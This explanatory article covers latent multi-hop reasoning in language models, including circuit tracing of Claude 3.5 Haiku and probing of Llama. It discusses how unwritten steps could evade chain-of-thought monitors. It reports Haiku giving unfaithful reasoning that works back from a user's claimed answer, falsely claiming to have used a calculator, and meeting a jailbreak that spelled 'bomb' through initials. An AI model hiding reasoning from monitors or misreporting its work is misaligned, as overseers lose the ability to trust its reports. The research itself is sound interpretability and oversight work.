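# Latent multi-hop reasoning in language models and its bearing on chain-of-thought monitoring

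## What it means to reason without writing the steps

A large language model can answer a question that depends on two facts while writing only the answer. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". It doesn't write "Texas", though a person would need to identify the state to get from the city to the capital. Researchers call this latent multi-hop reasoning. It is "multi-hop" because the answer is more than one fact away from the question, and "latent" because the facts in between, if the model uses them at all, stay inside the network. The subject interests people who study how networks store and combine knowledge, and it matters to people who supervise AI systems by reading what those systems write while they work.

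### Layers, activations and the forward pass

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, special characters) and produces new tokens one at a time. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at the final "is" can receive information from "Dallas". The feed-forward part, also called a multi-layer perceptron, as in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), processes the information at each position separately.

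Neither part overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update in one line:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, and the two $\Delta$ terms are what that layer contributes. The network's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks the next token.

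A forward pass is a single run of the model from the input to the next token. It goes through the same number of layers however hard the question is. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, uses 80 layers for every token it produces, and Llama 3 8B uses 32.

To produce a second token, the software appends the first one to the input and runs the network again. This loop gives a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, its computational value. Within one forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. This is true of attention too, since layer 40 at one position can read only what layer 39 produced there and at earlier positions. If a network works out "Texas" at layer 60, but the layers that can look up the capital of Texas sit around layer 30, "Texas" arrives too late for the lookup. If the model instead writes "Dallas is in Texas",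 the word "Texas" enters the next pass at the first layer, so every layer can use it and the model only has to recall the capital.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the chain of thought as working memory, and as the only route by which information gets from later layers back to earlier ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, make the same point by counting the computations that must happen one after another. The number of these computations cannot exceed the model's fixed number of layers unless the model writes out steps, in which case it can grow with the length of the text.

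Latent reasoning means intermediate steps that a model computes in its activations and does not write as text. Some researchers call it "implicit reasoning", and *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, contrasts it with the "explicit" reasoning of a chain of thought. A model can do both at once, because each token of a chain of thought comes from its own full forward pass, which may compute much that the token doesn't show. Researchers who want to study latent reasoning by itself therefore make the model answer immediately without writing any steps, a test condition known as no-CoT.

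### Two hops from Dallas to Austin

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) represents a fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation, and the entity the relation leads to. A two-hop question joins two triplets, $(e_1, r_1, e_2)$ and $(e_2, r_2, e_3)$, that share the entity $e_2$.

| Symbol | Role | In the Dallas question |
|---|---|---|
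| $e_1$ | entity named in the question | Dallas |
| $r_1$ | first relation | state containing it |
| $e_2$ | bridge entity | Texas |
| $r_2$ | second relation | capital |
| $e_3$ | answer | Austin |

If each relation is a function, the first hop is $r_1(e_1) = e_2$, the second is $r_2(e_2) = e_3$, and the answer to the whole question is $r_2(r_1(e_1))$. This works only when each relation has one clear value, so Yang and colleagues kept to facts with a single or best-known answer. The intermediate answer, $e_2$, is called the bridge entity. The question describes it ("the state containing Dallas") without naming it. Replacing the description with the name leaves a one-hop question, "the capital of Texas is", which has the same correct answer but requires retrieving one fewer fact. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) uses the general form, in which a question with $k$ hops has $k-1$ bridge entities.

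A model could reach "Austin" by composing the two facts. Its activations would come to represent Texas, and later layers would use that representation to retrieve the capital. It could also have memorized a direct link from Dallas to Austin, since the two cities often appear together in text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* that a model may have learned to connect the first entity directly to the answer if both appeared in the same training text. Or the model could guess Austin because the question calls for a state capital and Austin is a well-known one, and a popular answer will sometimes be right. The last two routes are shortcuts, meaning they reach the right answer without using the bridge entity, Texas.

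Some cases fall between these routes. A network might store "capital of the state containing" as a single relation and apply it to any city. It would then skip the bridge, the state, without having memorized the answer for each city. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) found that models answer some kinds of two-step question with no detectable trace of the middle step. A model can also use several routes at once. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expect a prediction to draw on several pathways together, from shallow word association to real multi-hop reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found both a two-step route and a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Dallas prompt.

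All of these routes produce the same word, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. They produce different answers only when something changes. Suppose an engineer edits the network so that it gives Houston as the capital of Texas. A model that composes should now also answer "Houston" to the Dallas question, while a model with a memorized link will still answer "Austin".

An easier check is to remove part of the question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, built 82,020 two-hop questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", and gave each model two incomplete versions of each. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, so a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably naming a popular person. "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the relation between the song and its performer, so the same answer suggests a direct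 association between the song and Ono. Across the six models they used, this filter removed roughly 10 to 14 percent of the questions. The filter is coarse, because a model may have memorized a link that only the full wording triggers, and it would not catch that question.

### The compositionality gap

Systematic measurement goes back to 2022, when Ofir Press and colleagues put two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts to OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The models often failed to answer the combined question although they could answer each half separately. Press and colleagues named this shortfall the compositionality gap. As a share of the questions where a model has both facts, it is

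$$\text{gap} = 1 - P(\text{two-hop answer right} \mid \text{both single hops right})$$

so that a gap of 40 percent means the model had both pieces and still missed the combined answer two times in five. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) still treats two-hop questions as the canonical setting for multi-hop work, and notes that later studies found the failures to vary with the domain and the test.

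Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the measurement on later models and a wider range of tasks. Some tasks chained facts, such as going from a book to its author to the author's year of birth. Others chained small operations, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. The researchers showed the model ten worked examples and then asked for the answer directly. Depending on the task, Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) failed on 20 to 100 percent of the cases where it could do each hop separately. Its success rate on the separate hops in a task did not predict its success rate on the combination.

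On a smaller set of four tasks, larger models did better, though the gains shrank with size. In Llama 3, the gap fell from 72 percent at 1 billion parameters to 39 percent at 405 billion, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. In OLMo 2, another family of open models, the gap fell from 74 percent at 1 billion parameters to 49 percent at 32 billion. Khandelwal and Pavlick also tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, compared with 49 percent for the ordinary GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens, so their smaller gaps aren't evidence of better latent reasoning.

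The gap measures failure. A large gap shows that knowing two facts is not enough for a model to combine them without writing the steps. A small gap is ambiguous, because a model can close it by learning to combine facts or by memorizing more direct links, and bigger models trained on more text have more opportunity to do both.

### Why unwritten steps matter for oversight

Latent reasoning, in which a step is absent from the text, is often confused with two other ways a chain of thought can mislead. The first is unfaithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses this term for a written explanation whose steps do not match the process that produced the answer. The second is a hidden code, in which the model writes out its steps but the tokens carry meanings that a human reader cannot decode. Korbak and colleagues consider such a code imaginable, but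 think that training on human text pulls models toward using words as people do. An unfaithful explanation often has some latent computation behind it, because it leaves out the real cause of the answer. But latent reasoning can also occur without unfaithfulness, as when a model answers "Austin" and gives no explanation that could be false.

Developers typically have one frontier model review another's actions together with the reasoning text in which it plans them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute. Reading that text to detect misbehavior is called chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from actions, outputs and other evidence, what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. A CoT monitor can't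 read reasoning steps that the model doesn't write down. It may still see the action that follows, but perhaps too late to stop it or with no sign of the motive. Korbak and colleagues recommend CoT monitoring, largely because they expect hard tasks to force models to write, but they concede that a chain of thought can look innocent while the harmful reasoning happens in activations, and that the more complex that reasoning can get, the fewer tasks require any writing. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) treats a model's ability to solve tasks without a chain of thought as one imperfect proxy for monitorability, and predicts that chains of thought will become less useful to monitors as models grow more intelligent. A plan to sabotage software would presumably take many more steps than the two lookups needed to get from Dallas to Austin.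 The risk therefore depends heavily on how many steps a model can complete without writing them down.

Researchers have studied that question in three ways. Circuit tracing follows the chain of influences inside a model on a single prompt, then alters activations to see whether the answer changes as predicted. It can establish that a particular model used "Texas" as an intermediate step, but not how often models do this. Measurements inside open models, whose parameters anyone can download, cover thousands of questions and show at which layers a bridge entity appears. However, a fact can be present in the activations without the model using it. Tests that look only at answers also work on closed commercial models. If they exclude questions the model could answer by a shortcut, they show how often composition succeeds, but not how the model does it.

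Training experiments avoid the shortcut problem by using invented people and places, so no text links the first entity to the answer unless the experimenters include it. They can then vary the training and see when composition appears, though the data are artificial and the models are often small. Mathematical theory establishes limits on what a given number of layers can compute. The no-CoT time horizon measures how much work a model can do overall without writing out steps. It is the time people need for tasks that the model gets right half the time without writing anything.

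None of this work measures what a monitor would miss. Researchers study that by running controlled tests in which a model has something to hide and a monitor tries to catch it, and by examining the behavior of released models. A separate line of research tries to read the unwritten steps directly from the activations. If this worked reliably, an overseer could use it when the steps don't appear in the text.

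## Circuit tracing in Claude, from Dallas to Austin

The most detailed evidence that a model uses an unwritten step comes from Lindsey and colleagues, who in March 2025 traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes one short prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full. The researchers build a more readable stand-in for part of the network, use it to map how the model produced one answer, and then test the map on the original model.

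### Building an attribution graph

The units in a feed-forward layer, called neurons, are hard to interpret individually because, according to Lindsey and colleagues, a typical neuron performs many unrelated functions. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's feed-forward layers using different units, called features. The transcoder has 30 million features, of which an average of only 235 are active at each token. A feature often represents something a person can recognize, such as a word, a place, or the fact that the name of a capital is about to follow. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely.

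"Cross-layer" means that a feature reads the model's vector at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues write this as

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $x^\ell$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the activations of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the transcoder's attempt at the feed-forward output. The matrices $W$ are what the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards a close match to the real output and penalizes the use of many features at once.

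The transcoder doesn't match the model closely enough to replace it. Its normalized reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7 percent. In a smaller 18-layer research model, where the error was about half that, a version running entirely on transcoder features picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. So for each prompt the researchers add back the transcoder's errors as "error nodes" with no interpretation. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how strongly each position weights each earlier one. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt by construction, so the agreement is no evidence that the features are the right explanation.

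Fixing the attention patterns has a mathematical benefit. The total input to any feature $t$ becomes a plain sum over the things that feed it:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active source $s$ is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term in the sum is one source's contribution, which the researchers draw as an arrow. The resulting diagram, an attribution graph, runs from the input tokens through the active features to the candidate next words. Error nodes have no incoming arrows, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

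Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows. A pruning step removes the features that have little direct or indirect influence on the answer. This typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and reduces the behavior explained by about 20 percent. Hundreds of features may remain, which the researchers sort by hand into groups, or "supernodes", whose members have related meanings and play similar roles in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

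The graph is a hypothesis about Haiku, which Lindsey and colleagues test with interventions, or deliberate changes to Haiku's activations. To suppress a group of features, they set the features to a negative multiple of their normal values, run the rest of the network, and record the new output. They finalized their labels and groupings before measuring any effects. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because some of the agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic. The intervention holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, so features below that layer can only respond as the graph predicts.

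### The graph for the Dallas prompt

Lindsey and colleagues identified six groups of features. Three respond to the words "Dallas", "state" and "capital" in the prompt. The fourth represents Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. This group contains several narrow features, including one for Texas law and government, that the researchers treat as jointly representing the state, but no general Texas feature. The other two groups affect the output. "Say a capital" features make the names of capitals more likely, and "say Austin" features make "Austin" more likely. One "say Austin" feature is also active on text about landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers classified it by the word it promotes.

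The Dallas features, with some help from the "state" features, activate the Texas features. Meanwhile, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" group. Together, the Texas and "say a capital" features raise the probability of "Austin", both by acting directly on the output and by activating the "say Austin" group. So the network starts the second hop, from a state to its capital, before it finishes the first, from Dallas to Texas. The bridge entity, Texas, determines which capital it names.

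The graph also has an arrow from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Lindsey and colleagues call the two routes together a coherent feedforward loop, a term from biology for a circuit in which one element influences another both directly and through an intermediate, in the same direction. They found parallel routes on almost every prompt they examined. For example, when Haiku names the sport Michael Jordan plays, features tied to Jordan promote "basketball", while the word "sport" separately promotes sports in general.

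The direct arrow is somewhat suspect, though, because a cross-layer transcoder tends to shorten chains. A feature that can write to every later layer can do in one step what the original network does over several. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for which a transcoder trained separately on each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over a series of layers. The cross-layer version didn't show this exchange, and its average path from input to output was 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer version. The arrow from Dallas to "Austin" could therefore be a memorized link or what remains of a longer chain. This distortion hides intermediate steps, but it gives no reason to doubt a visible one, such as Texas.

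### Suppressing Texas, then replacing it

The researchers suppressed five of the groups in turn, setting each to minus two times its normal value.

| Features suppressed | What Haiku then gives as the next word |
|---|---|
| none | Austin (98%) |
| "Dallas" | Albany (34%), Sacramento (33%) |
| "Texas" | nothing above 11%; Austin falls to 6% |
| "capital" | Texas (66%) |
| "say a capital" | Texas (76%), Houston (3%) |
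| "state" | Austin (91%) |

Suppressing the Dallas features deactivates the Texas features but leaves the "say a capital" group active, and Haiku names the capital of some other state. Suppressing the "capital" features removes the second hop, so Haiku answers "Texas", the bridge entity it normally leaves unwritten. Suppressing the "state" features has little effect, perhaps because "Dallas" is enough to activate the Texas features.

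Suppressing the Texas features leaves the direct route from Dallas in place, yet the probability of "Austin" drops from 98 percent to 6. That suggests the answer depends mostly on the route through Texas. The drop doesn't measure how much the direct route contributes, because the features are set to a negative multiple of their original values, not just switched off. This pushes the network away from Texas, and so probably away from Austin too.

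In the most persuasive experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". They repeated the swap with four other places.

| Prompt that supplied the features | Place inserted | Strength | Haiku's answer to the Dallas prompt |
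|---|---|---|---|
| state containing Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento (97%) |
| state containing Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta (78%) |
| province containing Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria (92%) |
| country containing Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing (66%) |
| empire containing Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople (93%) |

The later layers evidently retrieve the capital of whatever place the bridge features represent. A visible Texas feature would be weak evidence for this by itself, because the word "Dallas" may activate it, as it might activate features for cowboys or oil, without any effect on the answer. Suppressing the feature rules that out, but forcing activations to values the network never normally produces may just break the network, which would also stop it answering "Austin". Damage would not make it answer "Sacramento" when California's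 features are swapped in. If the bridge features determine the answer, each swap should produce a particular capital that appears nowhere in the prompt, and it did for all five places. A memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not produce these answers, since Dallas was still in the prompt.

The California and Georgia swaps needed features at only twice their original strength, but the last three needed eight times. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a province, a country or an empire fits less naturally into a circuit that usually handles American states. The stronger injection makes it harder to be sure that the network is working as it does in ordinary use.

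### Other steps that Haiku doesn't write

A medical example has the same structure but more inputs. The researchers described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked Haiku which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. Its two most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder of pregnancy. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, but features for it were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word. The preeclampsia features received their strongest input from the pregnancy features, followed by those for high blood pressure, and in turn activated features for further symptoms.

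Weaker features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku instead suggested asking about decreased appetite and explained that the patient might have an inflamed gallbladder. So the original question depended on a diagnosis that Haiku had not yet written. Haiku did name preeclampsia later, in its rationale, so a reader would have learned of this intermediate step only after seeing the answer.

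This case has textbook symptoms and an obvious diagnosis, but others were less clear. Given the case of a 45-year-old man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku asked about chest pain, which is a good question for telling heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. In the graph, features for both diagnoses promoted "chest", but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model had compared the two.

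A network has to compute intermediate results without outputting them as the answer. Haiku completes the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The graph has features for 4 + 5 and for 3 × 9, and another that appears to mark the 9 as an intermediate result. This last feature's strongest negative effect is on the output "9", which would help stop the model from giving 9 as the answer. The evidence that it plays this role is thin, because most of the suppression of "9" in the graph came from error nodes, the part of the computation that researchers can't interpret.

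An unwritten step can also last beyond a single forward pass. Asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the line to one ending in "a powerful habit", so the planned word had shaped the words leading up to it. Lindsey and colleagues then inserted a planned word, "rabbit" or "green", in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line on that word 70 percent of the time. In the Dallas case the step and the answer fall within one pass, whereas here later passes can use attention to access the plan in the activations at the line break.

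Sometimes Haiku doesn't combine information internally. In one attempt to get around its safety training, a user hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a four-word phrase and asked the model to put them together and explain how to make one. Haiku wrote the word correctly, but the graph shows that it assembled the letters through separate processes and never combined their results inside the network into the idea of a bomb. It connected the word with the request for instructions, a step a person would find trivial, only after writing "To make a bomb", and it refused a sentence later. When the researchers activated a feature for bomb-making as soon as the word appeared, they could get the model to refuse at once.

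### When the written steps match the circuit

In all of these examples, the intermediate step did not appear in the text before the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also used their method on problems where Haiku wrote a chain of thought, and compared the written steps with the traced ones. They picked three problems in which the model writes the digit 8 at a crucial point.

In one example, Haiku has to multiply the square root of 0.64 by 5 and round down. It writes that the root is 0.8, which accurately describes its computation, since the graph shows features for taking a square root acting on 64 to give 8.

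Another replaces the square root with the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't work out directly. Haiku writes that it used a calculator, which it didn't have, and gives a value of about −0.89. The true value is about 0.755. The graph shows no sign of a calculation, and the answer looks like a guess. Because the graph is incomplete, Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out a computation they failed to see, such as a bias toward digits common in cosines.

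The third problem uses the same cosine, but the user claims to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku writes that the cosine is about 0.8, multiplies by 5 and confirms the user's result. Its written reasoning presents 4 as the result of this calculation, but the network works backward from the user's answer. Features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 combine to produce 0.8, the number that gives 4 when multiplied by 5. Suppressing any one group of features in this circuit cut the probability of "8" from 67 percent to 9 percent or less. When the researchers changed the user's claimed answer to 1, 2 or 3, Haiku adjusted its cosine to fit. In the square-root problem, the same changes had no effect on its final answer.

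This third problem is the difficult one for someone monitoring the chain of thought, because every written step is ordinary arithmetic and the step that matters, dividing the desired answer by 5, is latent. The bias can be found without a transcoder by varying the user's claim, as the researchers did. The graph adds part of the mechanism. It doesn't explain why the model took up the user's answer, because that depends on attention patterns, which the method copies from the original model without explaining. The researchers also had a good idea of what they would find, and an auditor who didn't know which kind of flaw to look for would have a harder time.

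A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also differ from the computation that produced it. Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out that the last digit is 5, and then combines the results. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1.

### How far the examples reach

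Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are drawn from those successes. They call the examples existence proofs and say their sample is biased by what their tools can detect.

That bias matters for latent reasoning because the method works worst on long chains. A trace loses information at every step, and the errors compound. The researchers hadn't extended the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and each graph explains only one output token. The transcoder may also have no features for obscure subjects, in which case error nodes dominate the graph. We should therefore expect a shortage of traced examples with five or ten silent steps, whether or not models are capable of them.

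A graph that looks convincing may still describe the original model poorly. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another, as predicted by the graphs, with what happened when they switched off the first feature in the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings, which is respectable for a method of generating hypotheses. But when they changed activations in both the stand-in and the original, the two responded in roughly similar ways one layer later and then increasingly diverged over the following layers. The experiments also normally keep attention patterns at their original values. In the bomb example, whether the model refused or carried on after a particular intervention depended on whether the researchers let attention change. They have since extended the method to break down attention as well, but the Dallas graph was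 made before that.

Lindsey and colleagues describe grouping features by hand as subjective and likely to lose information. For example, a researcher had to decide that a feature for Texas law belonged in the group labeled "Texas". The swaps reduce this worry considerably for the Dallas prompt, since replacing a badly chosen "Texas" group would hardly have produced the right capital every time. For graphs without such tests, the conclusions depend more on whether the labels are accurate.

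Grouping features is also slow. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one prompt takes an experienced person about two hours. Its author had spent several days annotating printed activations from the Dallas graph by hand before looking for a way to automate the job. The resulting method gives the model short additional prompts about concepts such as Texas, measures which features respond, and groups features by that response. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) presents the method as a way to reduce the labor of labeling. The method takes the attribution graph as given, so it can make the grouping more consistent but can't correct errors in the graph.

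### Open tools and later Claude models

Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment because Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's parameters, but they can apply the method to open models. The software library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models that have trained transcoders, displays them in the interface Anthropic used, and lets users set features to any value and observe the output. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also rebuilt the method to test it on a simple mechanism that researchers already understood. Such a test addresses a weakness of the Dallas study, where researchers had no known circuit to check the graph against.

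Training the transcoder is the most resource-intensive step, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) offers an open library for doing it at scale. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses circuit-tracer to study planning ahead, as in the rhyming couplet, instead of the recall of chained facts. Each of its graphs covers only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. All this work makes circuit tracing much easier to check than it was in March 2025, but it has not yet established how often a given model passes through the bridge entity, as Claude did in the Dallas example, over thousands of questions.

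Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. For later Claude models, the main evidence comes from a different technique, which Anthropic published in July 2026. It reads out concepts that the model holds in a form it could put into words, but unlike the Dallas graph, it doesn't attempt to trace step by step what caused them. Anthropic reports that when researchers gave Claude a multi-step math problem, the intermediate steps appeared in these internal representations in the right order, though not in the text. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, accepts in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate values during a forward pass. He expects the technique to be useful but limited, mainly as a source of hypotheses about odd behavior. So latent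 multi-hop reasoning is not limited to Haiku or to questions about state capitals.

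## Finding the intermediate fact inside open models

Researchers outside Anthropic work mostly on open models such as Meta's Llama, using simpler tools than attribution graphs. They check whether the vector at one layer and position contains the bridge entity, and whether altering that vector changes the answer.

### Reading and copying activations

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist described in 2020, converts an intermediate layer's vector directly into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last one. If "Texas" ranks near the top, the vector contains something that the output step would turn into "Texas". The method takes almost no compute, but it assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same format as the last one, and its readings from early layers are often meaningless. It also reads one token at a time, so a researcher looking for Stevie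 Wonder can only search for "Stevie".

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a model to put the contents of a hidden vector into words. Biran and colleagues ran a question through the network and saved the vector at one position and layer. They then ran a second prompt, which gave short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with the placeholder "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with the saved one, and the model continued the pattern by naming and describing something. If it named John Lennon, the researchers counted the saved vector as containing John Lennon. Patchscopes can produce names that are several tokens long, and it finds entities in early layers where the logit lens misses them.

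Both methods are only observational, so researchers combine them with interventions, such as shifting a vector in a chosen direction or copying it into another layer.

### Recall of the bridge entity in Llama 2

Yang and colleagues published an early large test of this kind in February 2024. They ran three sizes of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 45,595 two-hop questions of 52 kinds. In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", for example, the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested the two hops separately.

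For the hop from song to singer, they asked whether an indirect mention of Stevie Wonder raises the network's recall of him. They defined recall with the logit lens:

$$\text{EntRec}^{\ell}(e_2) = \log \text{softmax}\left(\text{LayerNorm}(x^{\ell})\, W_U\right)_{e_2}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the layer-$\ell$ vector at the last token of the description "the singer of 'Superstition'", $W_U$ is the matrix that converts vectors into token scores, and the subscript selects the first token of the bridge entity's name. The score is therefore the log probability that the logit lens gives to "Stevie". The researchers compared it with the score after changing either the song (to "Thriller") or the relation (to "a plagiarist of"), so that the prompt no longer described Stevie Wonder. If the description made no difference, the original prompt would score higher about half the time.

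For the hop from singer to mother, they asked whether greater recall makes the answer more consistent with the model's answer to the one-hop prompt, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". With $p_2$ and $p_1$ as the output probabilities for the two-hop and one-hop prompts, the consistency score is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}H(p_2, p_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(p_1, p_2)$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as two distributions diverge. They moved the vector slightly in the direction that raises recall fastest, $x^\ell + \alpha \nabla \text{EntRec}(x^\ell)$, and counted how often consistency rose as $\alpha$ increased from zero. The measure works even if the model has the wrong name for Stevie Wonder's mother, because it only compares the two responses.

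| How often, in each model's best layer | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right song raises recall of the singer | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| The right relation raises recall of the singer | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Greater recall makes the answer more consistent | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The evidence was strong for the first hop and moderate for the second, and only the first hop improved with model size. Results varied widely by type of question. When the question asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, naming the right anthem raised recall of the country at least 92 percent of the time in every model, and greater recall raised consistency at least 82 percent of the time.

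Yang and colleagues say their figures may be a lower bound, since they looked for one pathway at a single layer and only for the first token of a name. Other features of the test could inflate the figures. They report the best layer, which for the 7B model's 71 percent was the last one. The score there is the probability that the model would write "Stevie" next, and there are no later layers to look up his mother. Both tests succeeded together on 46 percent of questions in the 7B model, well above the 25 percent expected by chance. But two unrelated tests with success rates of 71 and 64 percent would both succeed about 45 percent of the time, so the combined figure adds little evidence that the hops work together on the same questions.

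The researchers suggested that the lack of progress on the second hop might explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink as GPT-3 models got larger. The gap has since narrowed somewhat in larger Llama 3 models, so the scaling result is best treated as a finding about Llama 2.

### Bridge entities that arrive too late

A few months later, Biran and colleagues asked where in the network each hop takes place. They compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions it got wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately. They applied Patchscopes to "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" at two positions, the end of the description ("Imagine") and the final word ("is").

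On correctly answered questions, they could read the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the model, mostly in early layers. They could read the answer at the final word, "is", in 71 to 86 percent of cases, typically in later layers. They also tested whether the model lost the answer when they blocked the final word from attending to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time. Using this test and two ways of reading the bridge entity at the final word, they detected relevant information moving between the positions in at least 78 percent of correctly answered questions. They propose that early layers identify John Lennon from the song, middle layers carry the result to the final word, and later layers identify Yoko Ono from Lennon.

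This arrangement can fail because a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer. If "John Lennon" becomes available only after the layers that can look up his spouse, the model fails to combine the two facts, even though it stores both.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They saved a vector from a higher layer, ran the same question again, inserted the vector at the same position in a lower layer, and let the network continue. The result of the first hop then reaches layers it had missed. The procedure adds no outside information, and the researchers don't need to know the bridge entity to use it. They counted a failure as repaired if any combination of source and target layer gave the right answer.

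| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Failures repaired, patching at "Imagine" / at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 9.1 | 41% / 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | layer 7.7 | layer 7.4 | 32% / 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | layer 8.9 | layer 11.9 | 39% / 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | layer 27.1 | layer 29.2 | 57% / 58% |
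| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | layer 5.4 | layer 4.9 | 66% / 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | layer 5.0 | layer 6.3 | 63% / 62% |

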